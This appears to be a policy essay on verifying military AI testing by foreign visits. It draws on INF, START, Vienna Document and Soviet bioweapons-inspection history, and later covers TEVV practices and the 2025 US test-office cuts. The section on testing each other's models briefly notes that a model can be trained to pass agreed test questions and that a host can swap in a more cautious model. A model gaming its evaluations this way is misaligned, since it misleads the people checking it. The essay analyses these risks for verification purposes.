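Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had to determine which missile was inside a sealed canister. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, whose range of 10,500 kilometres was outside the treaty's limits of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that the canister on an SS-25 launcher might contain an SS-20. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so their neutron signatures differed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how the two sides developed a routine check based on this difference.

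In the summer of 1989 an American team went to two Soviet bases, one for each missile, and measured the neutrons coming from the canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings on the spot, and these became the benchmark. At later inspections both sides recorded the new reading. The missile passed if this was within 50% of the benchmark; otherwise the host had to open the canister and show what was inside. Whatever the readings were, the inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened. A team of up to ten people had 24 hours to do all this, and both team chiefs signed the report before the visitors left.

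According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, radiation detection was the INF Treaty's only check that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons. It worked well because the detectors answered one yes-or-no question and the inspectors measured only the outside of the canister. A suspicious reading also led to a second look instead of an immediate accusation. But the detectors were meant for use at former INF bases, so they could not have found an SS-20 hidden elsewhere.

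Military AI offers no equivalent of a neutron reading, because a host can switch off a software mode but can't stop nuclear material from emitting neutrons. The procedures from earlier visits would still transfer well. Visitors could draw a drone by lot from a hangar instead of accepting the one the host has placed on the runway. The two sides could also agree in advance how to handle an odd result, for example by having the host repeat the trial and show the drone's internal log.

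### Sharing data from missile tests

The closest precedent for sharing AI test data is the exchange of missile telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, such as its acceleration and the timing of each stage's separation. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, required each side to broadcast this information during flight tests of its long-range ballistic missiles. Article X banned encryption, jamming and other ways of denying access, with limited exceptions. The testing side also had to hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. START limited the total payload that each side's missiles could carry, and telemetry helped the other side check how much a missile could carry.

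A host would have found it hard to forge these recordings, because the other side could pick up the original broadcast with its own receivers and compare the two.

START also required exhibitions, where each side displayed its missile types so that the other could confirm the declared technical details. During later inspections, inspectors could look at an uncovered missile from outside and measure it at points the escort designated, according to treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists. This limited right was useful because a missile's length and diameter are hard to disguise.

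The host also had to approve the visitors' instruments. The US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* required the inspecting side to hand over one of each item in its detector sets before first using the sets. The host then had 30 days to examine the equipment and say whether inspectors could use it.

New START, which took effect in 2011, required far less sharing of telemetry than START I. The two sides exchanged data on an equal number of launches, up to five a year, and the launching side chose which ones. The new treaty did not limit payload, so telemetry served mainly to build confidence. Inspectors also used neutron detectors to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear, a rare case in which visitors could check an absence by direct measurement.

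On-site inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and Fujimoto and Benz record that the treaty expired in February 2026.

For a drone, the equivalent of telemetry would be a log of what its sensors recorded, how its software scored each possible target, what the operator ordered and when the weapon fired. A well-equipped test range may already collect most of this. But outsiders can't observe the software's target scores, so the host could edit them before handing over the log. Visitors could use their own cameras and radar to check what is visible from outside, such as the drone's position and when it fired. If their records matched the log, the rest of it would be more credible, though still unproven.

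New START's rule, which let each side choose which of its launches to share data on, would also be a poor model. A military that could share any five of its fifty AI trials would leave out the embarrassing ones, which visitors most need to see. The original START rule, which covered nearly every flight, fits AI better but would expose far more of the host's secrets.

### Visits to biological weapons sites

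Biological weapons gave visitors much less to measure. The same fermenter can produce a vaccine ingredient or a weapon, and the same aerosol chamber can serve defensive or offensive research. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons but included no inspections. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their offensive programme at the end of 1971, months before the convention opened for signature.

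In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain. Under American and British pressure, President Gorbachev invited a joint team to visit parts of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that had employed Pasechnik. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in the visits, described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, hosted the team. He later moved to the United States and gave his own account in *Biohazard*, under the name Ken Alibek.

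Their accounts differ on how the two sides chose the sites. Kelly writes that the list consisted of four institutes Pasechnik had known well. Alibek recalls that his boss told him to decide which installations they could "sacrifice". He considered Pasechnik's own institute in Leningrad the easiest choice, because the visitors were bound to ask for it and he thought the staff had already removed the evidence. Kelly agrees that the long negotiations over access gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

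The visitors arrived in January 1991 and had two days at each site. According to Alibek, his side had told the bus driver not to hurry, and the institute directors used up more time with long speeches and lavish meals. At Obolensk, the director warned the visitors that entering some laboratories might mean weeks in quarantine. Alibek knew quarantine was unnecessary because he had ordered staff to disinfect the whole site.

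Chris Davis, who led the British group, asked to see a dark room there. His guide said the bulb was out, then tried to grab Davis's torch. When Davis lit the walls, he saw dents and pits that explosions had left, which the guide blamed on workmen's hammers. In Leningrad, the visitors stopped at a milling machine that the staff had found too heavy to move, and an official told them it was for grinding salt.

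Davis told Alibek over dinner that the visitors didn't believe a word of what they had been told. They were right, but they could not prove much. Alibek had feared that they would bring equipment able to detect viral DNA, which would have revealed smallpox at the institute in Koltsovo, but they brought none. When they asked to take samples, he offered to request permission and warned that the answer might take a while, so they dropped the request. Biopreparat reported to its superiors that the foreigners had become suspicious but could prove nothing.

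A Soviet team of 13 made a return visit to four American sites in December 1991. At Dugway Proving Ground, a large test range in Utah, they saw working grids for studying how biological agents spread in open air. Kelly explains that the grids were part of defensive efforts connected with the Gulf War. Elsewhere, the Soviets saw derelict equipment from the offensive programme that the United States had ended in 1969. They claimed that the Americans were keeping a mothballed capability. Some of them may have decided this in advance, since Alibek heard that the head of Biopreparat had told a delegate to bring back evidence of American weapons whatever the team saw.

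At Fort Detrick in Maryland, the Soviet team insisted on seeing a round building that their intelligence officers had marked as a possible test chamber. It contained a pile of greyish powder, which the Americans said was salt for icy roads. A Soviet colonel tasted it and confirmed that it was salt. The Americans had told the truth, unlike the official in Leningrad, who had lied about salt, but neither group of visitors was inclined to believe its hosts.

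### Why the later biological visits failed

Britain, the United States and Russia tried to set firmer terms for the visits in a trilateral agreement in September 1992. Russia agreed to open non-military biological sites, and the visiting side would give about 24 hours' notice. The process began with a Russian commission of inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. The commission found nothing wrong, and Kelly recalls that the British and American observers asked all the questions while the Russian investigators looked on.

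A British minister told Parliament that the visits to four Russian sites took place in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of the sites, the teams found signs of activity since 1975, including large-scale production in hardened buildings and chambers for testing aerosols. But the parties had agreed on legal boundaries for the sites, so a suspicious neighboring building could count as a separate site. The Russians would open it only if the visitors gave up another site on their list.

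Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the process ended in 1996. Leitenberg, who blames Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks, reported in 2014 that the three main ones were still closed.

Reciprocity also caused trouble. Russian teams visited two sites owned by Pfizer, but the drug company was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let them in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly writes that the drug industry's angry reaction contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a verification protocol for the convention. Demanding return visits also let Russia shift attention to Western facilities. But the insistence on reciprocity kept the process going and probably made the visits easier for Soviet facility directors to accept.

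The visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites the teams saw, and Kelly thinks they encouraged President Yeltsin to admit in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. But they never established whether Russia had stopped violating it. The visitors had no full declaration from the host to check, so they relied on defectors and satellite pictures. They also sent their findings only to Washington and London, whereas INF inspectors and their hosts signed a joint report on the spot. Managed access, a practice also found in the Chemical Weapons Convention, made matters worse here. Kelly concludes that it needs a high level of cooperation to succeed, and that hosts who abuse it create additional suspicion.

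Visits to military AI tests would have several of the same weaknesses. Software that identifies vehicles can help a human operator or choose targets without one, much as a fermenter can serve civilian or military purposes. Visitors would also lack a baseline unless the host first declared which systems it had and how each was supposed to work. The trouble with Pfizer could easily recur. Fujimoto and Benz point out that private companies lead AI development and that defence contractors have formed partnerships with them. A company that supplies a drone's software may object to foreign visitors even if the military welcomes them.

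Observers of military AI tests would, however, have an advantage over the visitors to Soviet sites. The Soviet hosts were hiding an entirely illegal programme, so almost any honest answer would have incriminated them. A military that has promised to test its drones properly can admit that it has drones, and even that some of them failed.

### Lessons for AI agreements

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) was an early attempt to apply this history to AI. It mainly covers rules for training large models on thousands of specialised chips, not weapons tests. But one of its example rules would require large models used in autonomous weapons to undergo training that makes them harder to fool.

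Baker found that the strongest verification systems for nuclear weapons had no known major failures and had detected the few known attempts at serious violations. International inspectors working under earlier, weaker systems concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments strengthened the system in response.

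Baker concluded from this record that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying AI rules through chips would be no worse than problems states had already managed with nuclear weapons. As preparation, Baker recommended that researchers develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data, and that states set up a limited verification system early, with powers they could expand quickly once they had the political will. Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems had grown out of a weaker one. For example, Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher.

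The optimism about chips does not apply well to test ranges, because small drones may not need specialised chips. A record of no known failures also leaves out any undiscovered violations. Baker studied only nuclear agreements, where inspectors could measure uranium, missiles and seismic waves. The biological visits went much worse, and they are a closer match for many claims about AI.

The advice to start small is more useful. A first visit might cover one older drone and one simple claim, such as that it stops on command. If it went well, both sides would have procedures to build on and some evidence that visitors can come without learning too much.

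But the history of CORRTEX shows that a modest first step can also be used to avoid the next one. A government that opposed any limits on autonomous weapons might gladly host demonstrations of stop commands for years. States that want more could write the next step into the first agreement, for example by specifying that the second visit will cover a drone in current service and that the visitors will choose which one flies.

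## Choosing how much access to offer

Once both sides have agreed which claim to check, they have to decide how much access the visitors will get. The host can offer anything from a manual published online to a permanent place for observers at the test range. More intrusive access exposes more of the host's secrets, but it doesn't always give the visitors better evidence. For example, they may learn less from reading a drone's code than from choosing when to withhold the order to fire during a test.

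| Form of access | What visitors learn | What the host risks | Claims it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published procedures and standards | How testers are supposed to work | Embarrassment if practice differs | A testing process exists |
| Shared test plans and summary results | What testers tried, and the scores the host reports | Revealing gaps in its testing and known limits of the system | Testing process; a first look at performance |
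| Staged demonstration | That the system can do a task at least once | Whatever trained eyes can pick up, such as speed and sensor placement | A minimum level of performance |
| Observation of a scheduled test | How crews and testers work, including when something goes wrong | Showing failures it did not expect | Testing process; performance on that day |
| Visit with a say in what is tested | How the system behaves in cases the host did not choose | Showing where the system breaks down | Performance; constraints |
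| Joint test | Measurements the visitors made themselves | Detailed performance data and its own testing methods | Performance; constraints |
| Resident observers | Whether testing continues as the software changes | Months of opportunities for spying | Testing process over time |

The order is approximate, since a joint test of a retired drone may expose less than a demonstration of a new one. None of these forms does much to show that a system lacks a capability or that a military keeps AI out of some function. To check that a system lacks a capability, visitors would need to open the machine, as in Mittelsteadt's scheme of open and closed zones.

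### From documents to resident observers

The proceedings of a 2023 workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, suggest that a defence ministry could publish its baseline tests, the minimum performance it demands, or the names of the officials who approve new systems, all without describing any particular weapon. Publishing only a list of the capabilities that need their approval would reveal even less. Publication proves little by itself, but later visitors can compare what the ministry published with what it does. If a published manual requires a new test after every software update, the ministry will have to explain any update it didn't test.

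The host could also share a system card, a document that describes what a model is for, where it fails and what testers found when they tried to make it misbehave. The workshop proceedings recommend that cards for military models cover the risk of operators relying too much on the machine, because after an accident it's often unclear whether the human or the software was responsible. They give the example of a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which a 2021 UN report described as an autonomous weapon used in combat. Experts disputed that description.

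Outsiders can rarely check a system card. Developers often write the card about their original model but release only a modified version, so nobody else can repeat the tests. A military also has reasons to exaggerate or understate its model's abilities. Test plans are more useful if the host shares them before the trials begin. If visitors know that 40 runs are planned, they will notice if the host reports only the best 25.

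Observers benefit from attending a scheduled test because the host's engineers need it for their own work. If the engineers made the test easier in order to impress foreigners, they would learn less about faults. The host could still invite observers only to the test it expects to go best, so observers should ask for the year's schedule and choose a test themselves.

Giving visitors a say in the test conditions can greatly improve the evidence. Suppose a host claims that its drone works in ten listed conditions, such as fog, dust and jamming, but it actually fails in three of them. If the host picks the conditions, the drone will always pass. If the visitors draw three of the ten by lot, the chance that they miss all three bad ones is:

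7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 ≈ 29%

With five draws, the chance falls to about 8%. The visitors see no more trials than if the host had chosen the conditions, but a failure would show them a real weakness in the drone.

In a joint test, the visitors also help design the trial and bring their own instruments, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988. Large groups of countries can run technical exercises together. The workshop proceedings cite Locked Shields, a yearly exercise in which NATO's cyber defence centre has teams attack and defend computer networks. More than two thousand experts from 32 countries took part in 2022. But the proceedings warn that even simulation exercises can be hard to organise where trust is low.

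Resident observers can see what short-term visitors miss, such as a retest that the host keeps postponing or an update released without testing. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for years under the INF Treaty, and some AI companies now give outside evaluators a similar standing presence. At a test range, residents would also have time to learn things unrelated to the claim being verified. Most hosts would probably refuse residents from a rival but might accept them from an ally or an independent institute.

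### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document already requires European states to show some new weapons to foreigners. It is an agreement among the 57 participating states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States, Canada and the countries of Central Asia. The agreement dates from 1990 and is politically binding (German Federal Foreign Office, *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, 2025). The current version is the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*. Each year, the states exchange information about their forces, main weapon systems and military budgets, and they give advance notice of large exercises.

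Paragraph 31 contains the duty to demonstrate new weapons, and the OSCE's *Decision No. 11/10* (2010) set out its present wording. The first state to deploy a new type of major weapon in the area the agreement covers must demonstrate it to all the others within a year of starting deployment. The decision also lets states hold the demonstration before formal deployment, which the OSCE notes can save money by allowing them to combine it with other events.

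This duty has large gaps for AI. Only the first state to deploy a type has to demonstrate it, so a second state could field the same vehicle with very different software without demonstrating it. The duty also depends on the type of equipment, so an update that lets an existing tank drive itself would probably not trigger it. The agreement covers major weapons such as tanks, armoured vehicles and combat aircraft, but not warships or nuclear command systems. It applies in Europe and Central Asia, so the United States doesn't have to demonstrate a weapon it keeps at home.

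The Vienna Document also provides for two kinds of checking visit:

- **Inspections** cover a chosen area, mainly to find out whether a state is holding a large exercise that it should have announced. Each state has to accept up to three a year, according to the OSCE. Inspectors may survey the area, but the host can keep them out of sensitive places.
- **Evaluation visits** go to individual military units at their home bases, to check what the state has reported about their personnel and equipment. A state must accept one visit a year for every 60 units it reports, or part of 60, up to a maximum of 15. A state that reports 130 units therefore has to accept three.

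According to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, states carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year between 1992 and 2012. States therefore have considerable experience receiving foreign officers, and visits to AI tests could borrow some of the same rules. A visit quota could grow with the number of AI systems a state declares. It would need to reserve places for rivals so that the host's friends could not use them all. The document's 2011 version introduced a list of topics for the briefings that commanders give visitors. A similar list for AI could require the host to state which software version is running and when it last failed a test.

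But the officers who make these visits mostly count things. They can compare the number of tanks in a shed with the number the host reported, but they can't tell by counting whether two identical-looking tanks run different software.

Political disputes have also weakened the agreement. The German Federal Foreign Office reports that Russia has blocked the regular updates since 2016 and rejected a modernisation package that 34 states proposed in 2019. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine used the agreement to ask for details of the Russian build-up around its borders. Russia did not answer, and Ukraine called an emergency meeting. Russia stopped taking part for good in March 2022. Armenia and Azerbaijan only partly apply the agreement, but as of December 2025 the other states were still carrying out a large number of visits and other measures.

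Russia's refusal to answer in 2022 was a useful warning, although the agreement provided no way to force an explanation. A narrower Cold War agreement lasted longer. In March 2024, Shoker and colleagues noted that Russia was still sharing information about missile launches with the United States under it.

### Miotto's case for showing hardware

Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, doesn't expect states to extend the Vienna Document to AI soon. Miotto proposes instead that states inside and outside Europe voluntarily copy the parts that would be easiest to accept, including demonstrations of new weapons that use AI.

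States are likely to refuse to let foreigners inspect their military AI software, because this might reveal weaknesses to an enemy. An inspection might also be inconclusive, since experts are unsure how to test AI properly. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, adds that militaries become more secretive about AI partly because the models are opaque even to their developers. Miotto expects states to find the observation of military activities too intrusive as well. Research on cyber agreements similarly suggests that rivals are unlikely to let each other watch their cyber exercises.

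Miotto thinks hardware is different because a neighbour often cares more about the host's intentions than about its code. If a state sends drones with AI navigation to gather intelligence along a border, the country on the other side will mainly want to know why. A demonstration can help answer that question without transferring software. In Miotto's example, the host shows an armoured vehicle planning a route and changing it on the way, and its officers explain what older vehicles could not do. The visitors never see the algorithm or its training data. The host may also welcome the chance to show adversaries its progress.

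A demonstration is a politically sensible place to start. OSCE states have accepted a duty to demonstrate new weapons for decades, and they adopted sixteen voluntary cyber security measures between 2013 and 2016, even though Russia seized Crimea in 2014. But Miotto admits that a demonstration would be "limited in scope", and the limits are severe for anyone trying to check a promise about AI.

### What a demonstration would fail to show

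If the visitors watch Miotto's vehicle cross two kilometres of rough ground and steer around a fallen tree, they still can't be sure that AI was driving. A hidden operator might have steered it by radio, or the host might have stored the route and the tree's position in advance.

The visitors also learn very little about how often the vehicle fails. If it gets stuck on one run in ten, it still has a 90% chance of a clean run during the demonstration. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less often than that, the host would need 29 clean runs in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Showing a failure rate below one in a hundred would take about 300 consecutive clean runs.

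The vehicle may also contain other AI that stays switched off during the demonstration, such as a program that recognises targets. Navigation is one of the least controversial military uses of AI, and visitors learn nothing from watching it about who decides to fire.

Miotto's claim that neighbours care mainly about intentions is only partly convincing. The same article also describes a drone that strays into a rival's airspace because its navigation fails, and so looks like an attacker. The neighbour would then care very much whether the software works. Miotto proposes a crisis hotline, which makes sense once the drone has crossed the border, but the host's explanation would be easier to believe if the neighbour had already seen how often the navigation failed.

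A host could make the demonstration much more informative while keeping its software secret. The visitors could choose the destination that morning, move some obstacles, ask the host to jam the radio link and request ten runs instead of one. A hidden remote driver would then probably lose control, and a stored route would be useless. Miotto contrasts showing hardware with inspecting software. Visits of this kind fall between the two, and for many claims they seem to offer the best balance between information and secrecy. However, the visitors may learn which obstacles stop the vehicle. A host that can't accept this could use an older model.

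### Testing each other's models

Hardware demonstrations are little help with AI that only gives advice, such as a program that ranks targets for an officer. Visitors would have to query the software itself. Shoker and colleagues suggested that signatories of the Political Declaration exchange the results of their red-teaming and of their evaluations, which measure what a model can do. They argued that this would show how a model behaves with less risk of revealing how its developers built it.

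States could share more as trust grew. They would begin with results and could then hold private red-teaming exercises. If those went well, they could exchange the prompts their red teams had used, along with questionnaires about their datasets.

In a private exercise, the visitors might sit at a terminal in a closed room and give the model invented reports, such as one describing a radar track that could be a bomber or an airliner. They would change the details and record what the model recommended each time. The model would stay on the host's computers. The visitors wouldn't all need to be engineers, since red-teaming a large model requires little background in machine learning, according to the 2023 workshop proceedings. An experienced air defence officer might ask better questions than a programmer.

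Shoker and colleagues also describe a benefit that doesn't depend on catching a cheater. If a state has already disclosed a fault in its model and the fault later causes an incident, other states are more likely to believe it was an accident. But a state planning a deliberate attack could use the disclosed fault as an excuse.

These exercises have problems that a drive across a test range does not. The visitors can't tell from a terminal which model is answering, so the host could connect them to a more cautious one. Developers can train a model to pass a fixed set of agreed test questions, so visitors need to keep some questions secret. A prompt that makes the model fail in the exercise can also fool it in war, so the host has a reason to end the exercise just as the visitors begin to find such prompts.

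The law can also limit access. According to the workshop proceedings, American export rules restrict what people may tell foreigners about military technology and some civilian technology with military uses. Many AI companies avoid the problem by red-teaming only with information the rules don't cover. That would be much harder with a model built to choose targets.

Sharing test results is a good way for friendly states to learn from each other, but it gives a suspicious state little it can check. A private exercise offers better evidence about the model being tested, but that evidence helps verify a promise about the deployed model only if the two are shown to be the same.

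### What states told UNIDIR

Puscas's small survey of May 2024 is the best available evidence on which of these measures governments might accept. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) invited delegates from every UN regional group to rate possible measures for AI. The delegates scored each measure from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for both political acceptability and expected impact.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
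|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish best practices and lessons from AI testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular talks between militaries on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state conducts legal reviews of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Set up a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

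Delegates found it noticeably easier to accept publishing lessons from testing than publishing how their states review the legality of weapons, although they expected the second to have slightly more impact. Funding and training for other countries' legal reviewers also scored higher than publishing review practices, at 3.3 for acceptability and 3.4 for impact. Puscas suggests that states may be less willing to share information about their own processes. That would fit the results, because a state can choose which testing lessons to publish, while an account of its legal reviews might reveal that it hardly conducts any.

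Nearly every measure on the list was publication, discussion, training or research, and none let foreigners watch a test or check a weapon. A visit to a test range would reveal much more about a state's processes than a published description of its legal reviews, so it would probably have scored below 3.0 for acceptability. Its impact score is harder to guess. Delegates gave their highest impact score to agreed principles for high-risk uses, which would commit them to something, so they may see more value in measures that demand more of them.

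The scores are only a rough guide. Puscas doesn't say how many people voted, and warns that the results only illustrate the views of the states that took part and that a larger group might have answered differently. If there were 20 voters, two of them raising a score by one point would raise the average by 0.1. The gap of 0.5 between the two kinds of publication is harder to attribute to chance, but most of the other differences are too small to mean much. Some participants also said that most of the measures were desirable in theory and that their scores reflected what seemed feasible at the time.

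A host can offer different countries different access. In the cyber research that Miotto cites, like-minded states are open even to observing each other's exercises, while rivals are more likely to stop at exchanging information about doctrine. If AI follows the same pattern, hosts will let allies influence the tests but show rivals only a demonstration. The governments that trust the host least would then get the weakest evidence, even though they need the strongest. A host that wants to reassure a rival would do better to offer it a demanding test of an older system than a polished display of its newest one.

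## Building test institutions that are worth opening

A host can offer a demanding test only if its military knows how to run one. Suppose a military tests its drones honestly but only by day, and foreign observers confirm that the drones find 95% of their targets. At night the same drones find only half. If they fly half of their wartime missions at night, their real success rate is about 73%, but the observers will believe it is 95%.

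A visiting team has a few days and can watch only a small number of trials. It depends on the host's own testers for everything else, so access is worth little if those testers do poor work. One sign of a good test office is that it regularly fails its own side's weapons, since visitors learn almost nothing from a pass if the office passes nearly everything.

### Why test spending is hard to fake

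A minister can announce rigorous testing for free, so other states have little reason to believe the announcement. Building a test range is more credible because it requires land, radars, jammers, targets and trained engineers. A state that wanted only to appear to test would have to pay for most of these anyway. It would then save little by not using them, and would lose the chance to find faults in its own weapons. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning an action worth its price to a sincere state but not to an insincere one.

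Spending on test institutions is evidence that a state tests, not that it is peaceful. Old spending also proves little about the present, because an expensive range can stand idle. Figures on current activity are better evidence, such as how many testers the military employs, how many reports they write and how often a weapon fails. Where countries publish these figures, outsiders can follow them without visiting and will notice cuts as well as investments.

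### What AI testing needs beyond ordinary weapons testing

Engineers have spent decades refining tests for aircraft and missiles, which behave the same way each time under the same conditions. In the SIPRI study *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) explain that these methods don't suit machine learning well. Testers can rarely prove mathematically that a learned system is reliable, so they rely on simulations and trials, which provide only partial evidence. The developmental test office of the US Department of Defense considers comprehensive testing and fixed configurations "unrealistic" for AI-enabled systems. Testers therefore have to choose their evidence carefully and judge how far it applies.

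Testers first need data that resembles the war they expect. This is hard to get because armies can seldom photograph an enemy's newest vehicles, and the enemy tries to stop them. Testers can fill the gaps with artificial images, but these may leave out whatever makes the real target difficult to recognize. They also have to keep test images separate from training images, since a model does unusually well on images it was trained on. Visitors can ask where the test images came from and who has had access to them.

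Simulation lets testers run thousands of situations that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage, but the results are useful only if the simulation matches reality. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that a dogfighting AI tested by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. When the AI flew a real aircraft, the safety pilots on board kept switching it off, often because of the same novel manoeuvres that had impressed its developers. The simulation had apparently left out how a person in the cockpit would react.

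Checking a simulation against real trials takes money and staff. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, said it had rejected one test plan and one broader test strategy that year because the programmes had not set aside enough resources for such checks. It also reported that recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two enemy threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated.

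Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, matters more for AI than for a conventional weapon because copies of an AI system share the same weaknesses. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that supports the Pentagon, warns that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. Where one pilot might mistake a bus for a tank, a thousand drones running the same model could all make that mistake on the same day.

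Testers then have to repeat their work whenever the software changes. In a 2025 talk at CNAS reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that updates may come within hours or days, whereas older military software changed every couple of years. Suppose a drone gets a weekly update, and each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault. The chance of at least one such fault within a year is:

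1 − 0.98⁵² ≈ 65%

If a quick retest catches nine in ten of these faults, the chance that one reaches the front falls to about 10%. Shanahan suggested training specialists to run such tests inside combat units, because a central facility would be too slow in wartime. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026) also covers runtime assurance, in which a simpler program monitors the AI during operation and intervenes if it leaves safe limits. Runtime assurance protects against some faults that nobody found in time.

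Tests need to cover the people who use the system as well as the system itself. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that military testing has concentrated on the machine and neglected how it works with its operators. DOT&E says that surveys are often the only way to assess operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. But surveys seem a poor way to detect excessive trust, because an operator who approves every recommendation may feel comfortable doing so.

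Finally, somebody other than the developer has to run the tests. The supplier wants to sell the system and the programme manager wants to deliver it on time, so both gain from an easy trial. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, or access to outside evaluators they trust. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* found that the Defense Department lacked standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI and relied on pilot projects led by vendors.

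### The 22 model practices

*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, completed in December 2024 by experts from America, China, India and Europe, makes many of the same recommendations. R. S. Panwar, Li Q. and Shanahan edited the text, which took nearly two years of discussion and revision. Ten of its 22 recommendations concern design and development, five concern deployment, and seven concern standards, incidents and confidence-building.

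Some of the recommendations are fairly specific. Militaries should repeat their tests before using a system in a different environment, and keep testing it until they retire it. If a weapon or an important decision-support system contains generative AI, they should state how much error they will tolerate and check that the system stays within that limit. They should take special care with systems that keep learning in the field, because these can drift into a state nobody has tested.

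Practice T deals with publication. It recommends that states release parts of their approach to testing and, where national security allows, consider publishing:

- documentation standards, along with policy and doctrine for designing AI-enabled systems;
- the criteria that determine how rigorously they test safety-critical components;
- the criteria by which they judge how severe an AI accident could be;
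- their standards and procedures for legal reviews;
- the process by which they weigh AI risks alongside a system's other risks.

The second and third items would be most useful to a visiting team. If a host has published a rule that any fault that could kill a friendly soldier requires a full retest, visitors can pick such a fault from the records and ask to see the retest.

Practice S concerns "high consequence incidents" during exercises or operations. Governments and international agencies should consider agreeing on which incidents require an investigation, and whether it should ever go beyond the country concerned. They should also consider what access investigators would get to secret information, how to fix the fault and how much to disclose. For example, if an autonomous drone strayed across a border during an exercise and killed someone, the neighbouring country would want evidence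 beyond the owner's assurance that it was an accident. Practice S leaves these questions open. States that had already hosted test visits would probably find these questions easier to answer, because investigators need many of the same logs and procedures as visitors.

The text is not binding because it came out of a "track 2" dialogue, in which academics and former officials cannot commit their governments. CNAS describes the aim as finding out whether experts from the different delegations could agree. They did, which is useful because a government can borrow their wording without appearing to accept a rival's proposal. Under Practice U, states would consider which of the practices could become part of a legally or politically binding agreement.

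The experts reached agreement by wording the practices loosely. For instance, test conditions should be "as close as possible" to those of deployment, a standard almost any military could claim to meet. The 22 practices do not include letting foreigners watch a test. A host and its visitors could still use the list as an agenda, with the host stating which practices it follows and the visitors choosing three for it to document.

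### American testing before and after the 2025 cuts

The United States publishes more about its military testing than most countries, so its problems are easier to see. When CNAS launched its assessment of American AI testing in March 2025, Shanahan said that nobody in the world was better at testing than the US services, but that the Pentagon was "not well postured yet" for AI.

Josh Wallin, who wrote the assessment, warned of "hidden AI", meaning AI components that a system's users or testers don't know about. CNAS recommended that contracts require suppliers to disclose them. Hidden AI also matters for foreign visitors, who may choose a system from the host's list of AI weapons, because an honest host could leave off a weapon that it didn't know contained AI. Wallin also wanted the department to give testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools, and to turn principles such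 as "equitability" into something testers can measure.

Two months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at DOT&E. Congress had created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. Its director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, which makes it harder for the military services to hide bad results. In his order, Hegseth described some of the office's work as redundant and said this slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* thought the cuts might speed up fielding but weaken independent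 oversight.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results a year later. The table combines the department figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) with the totals in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

| Authorised civilian posts at DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
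|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
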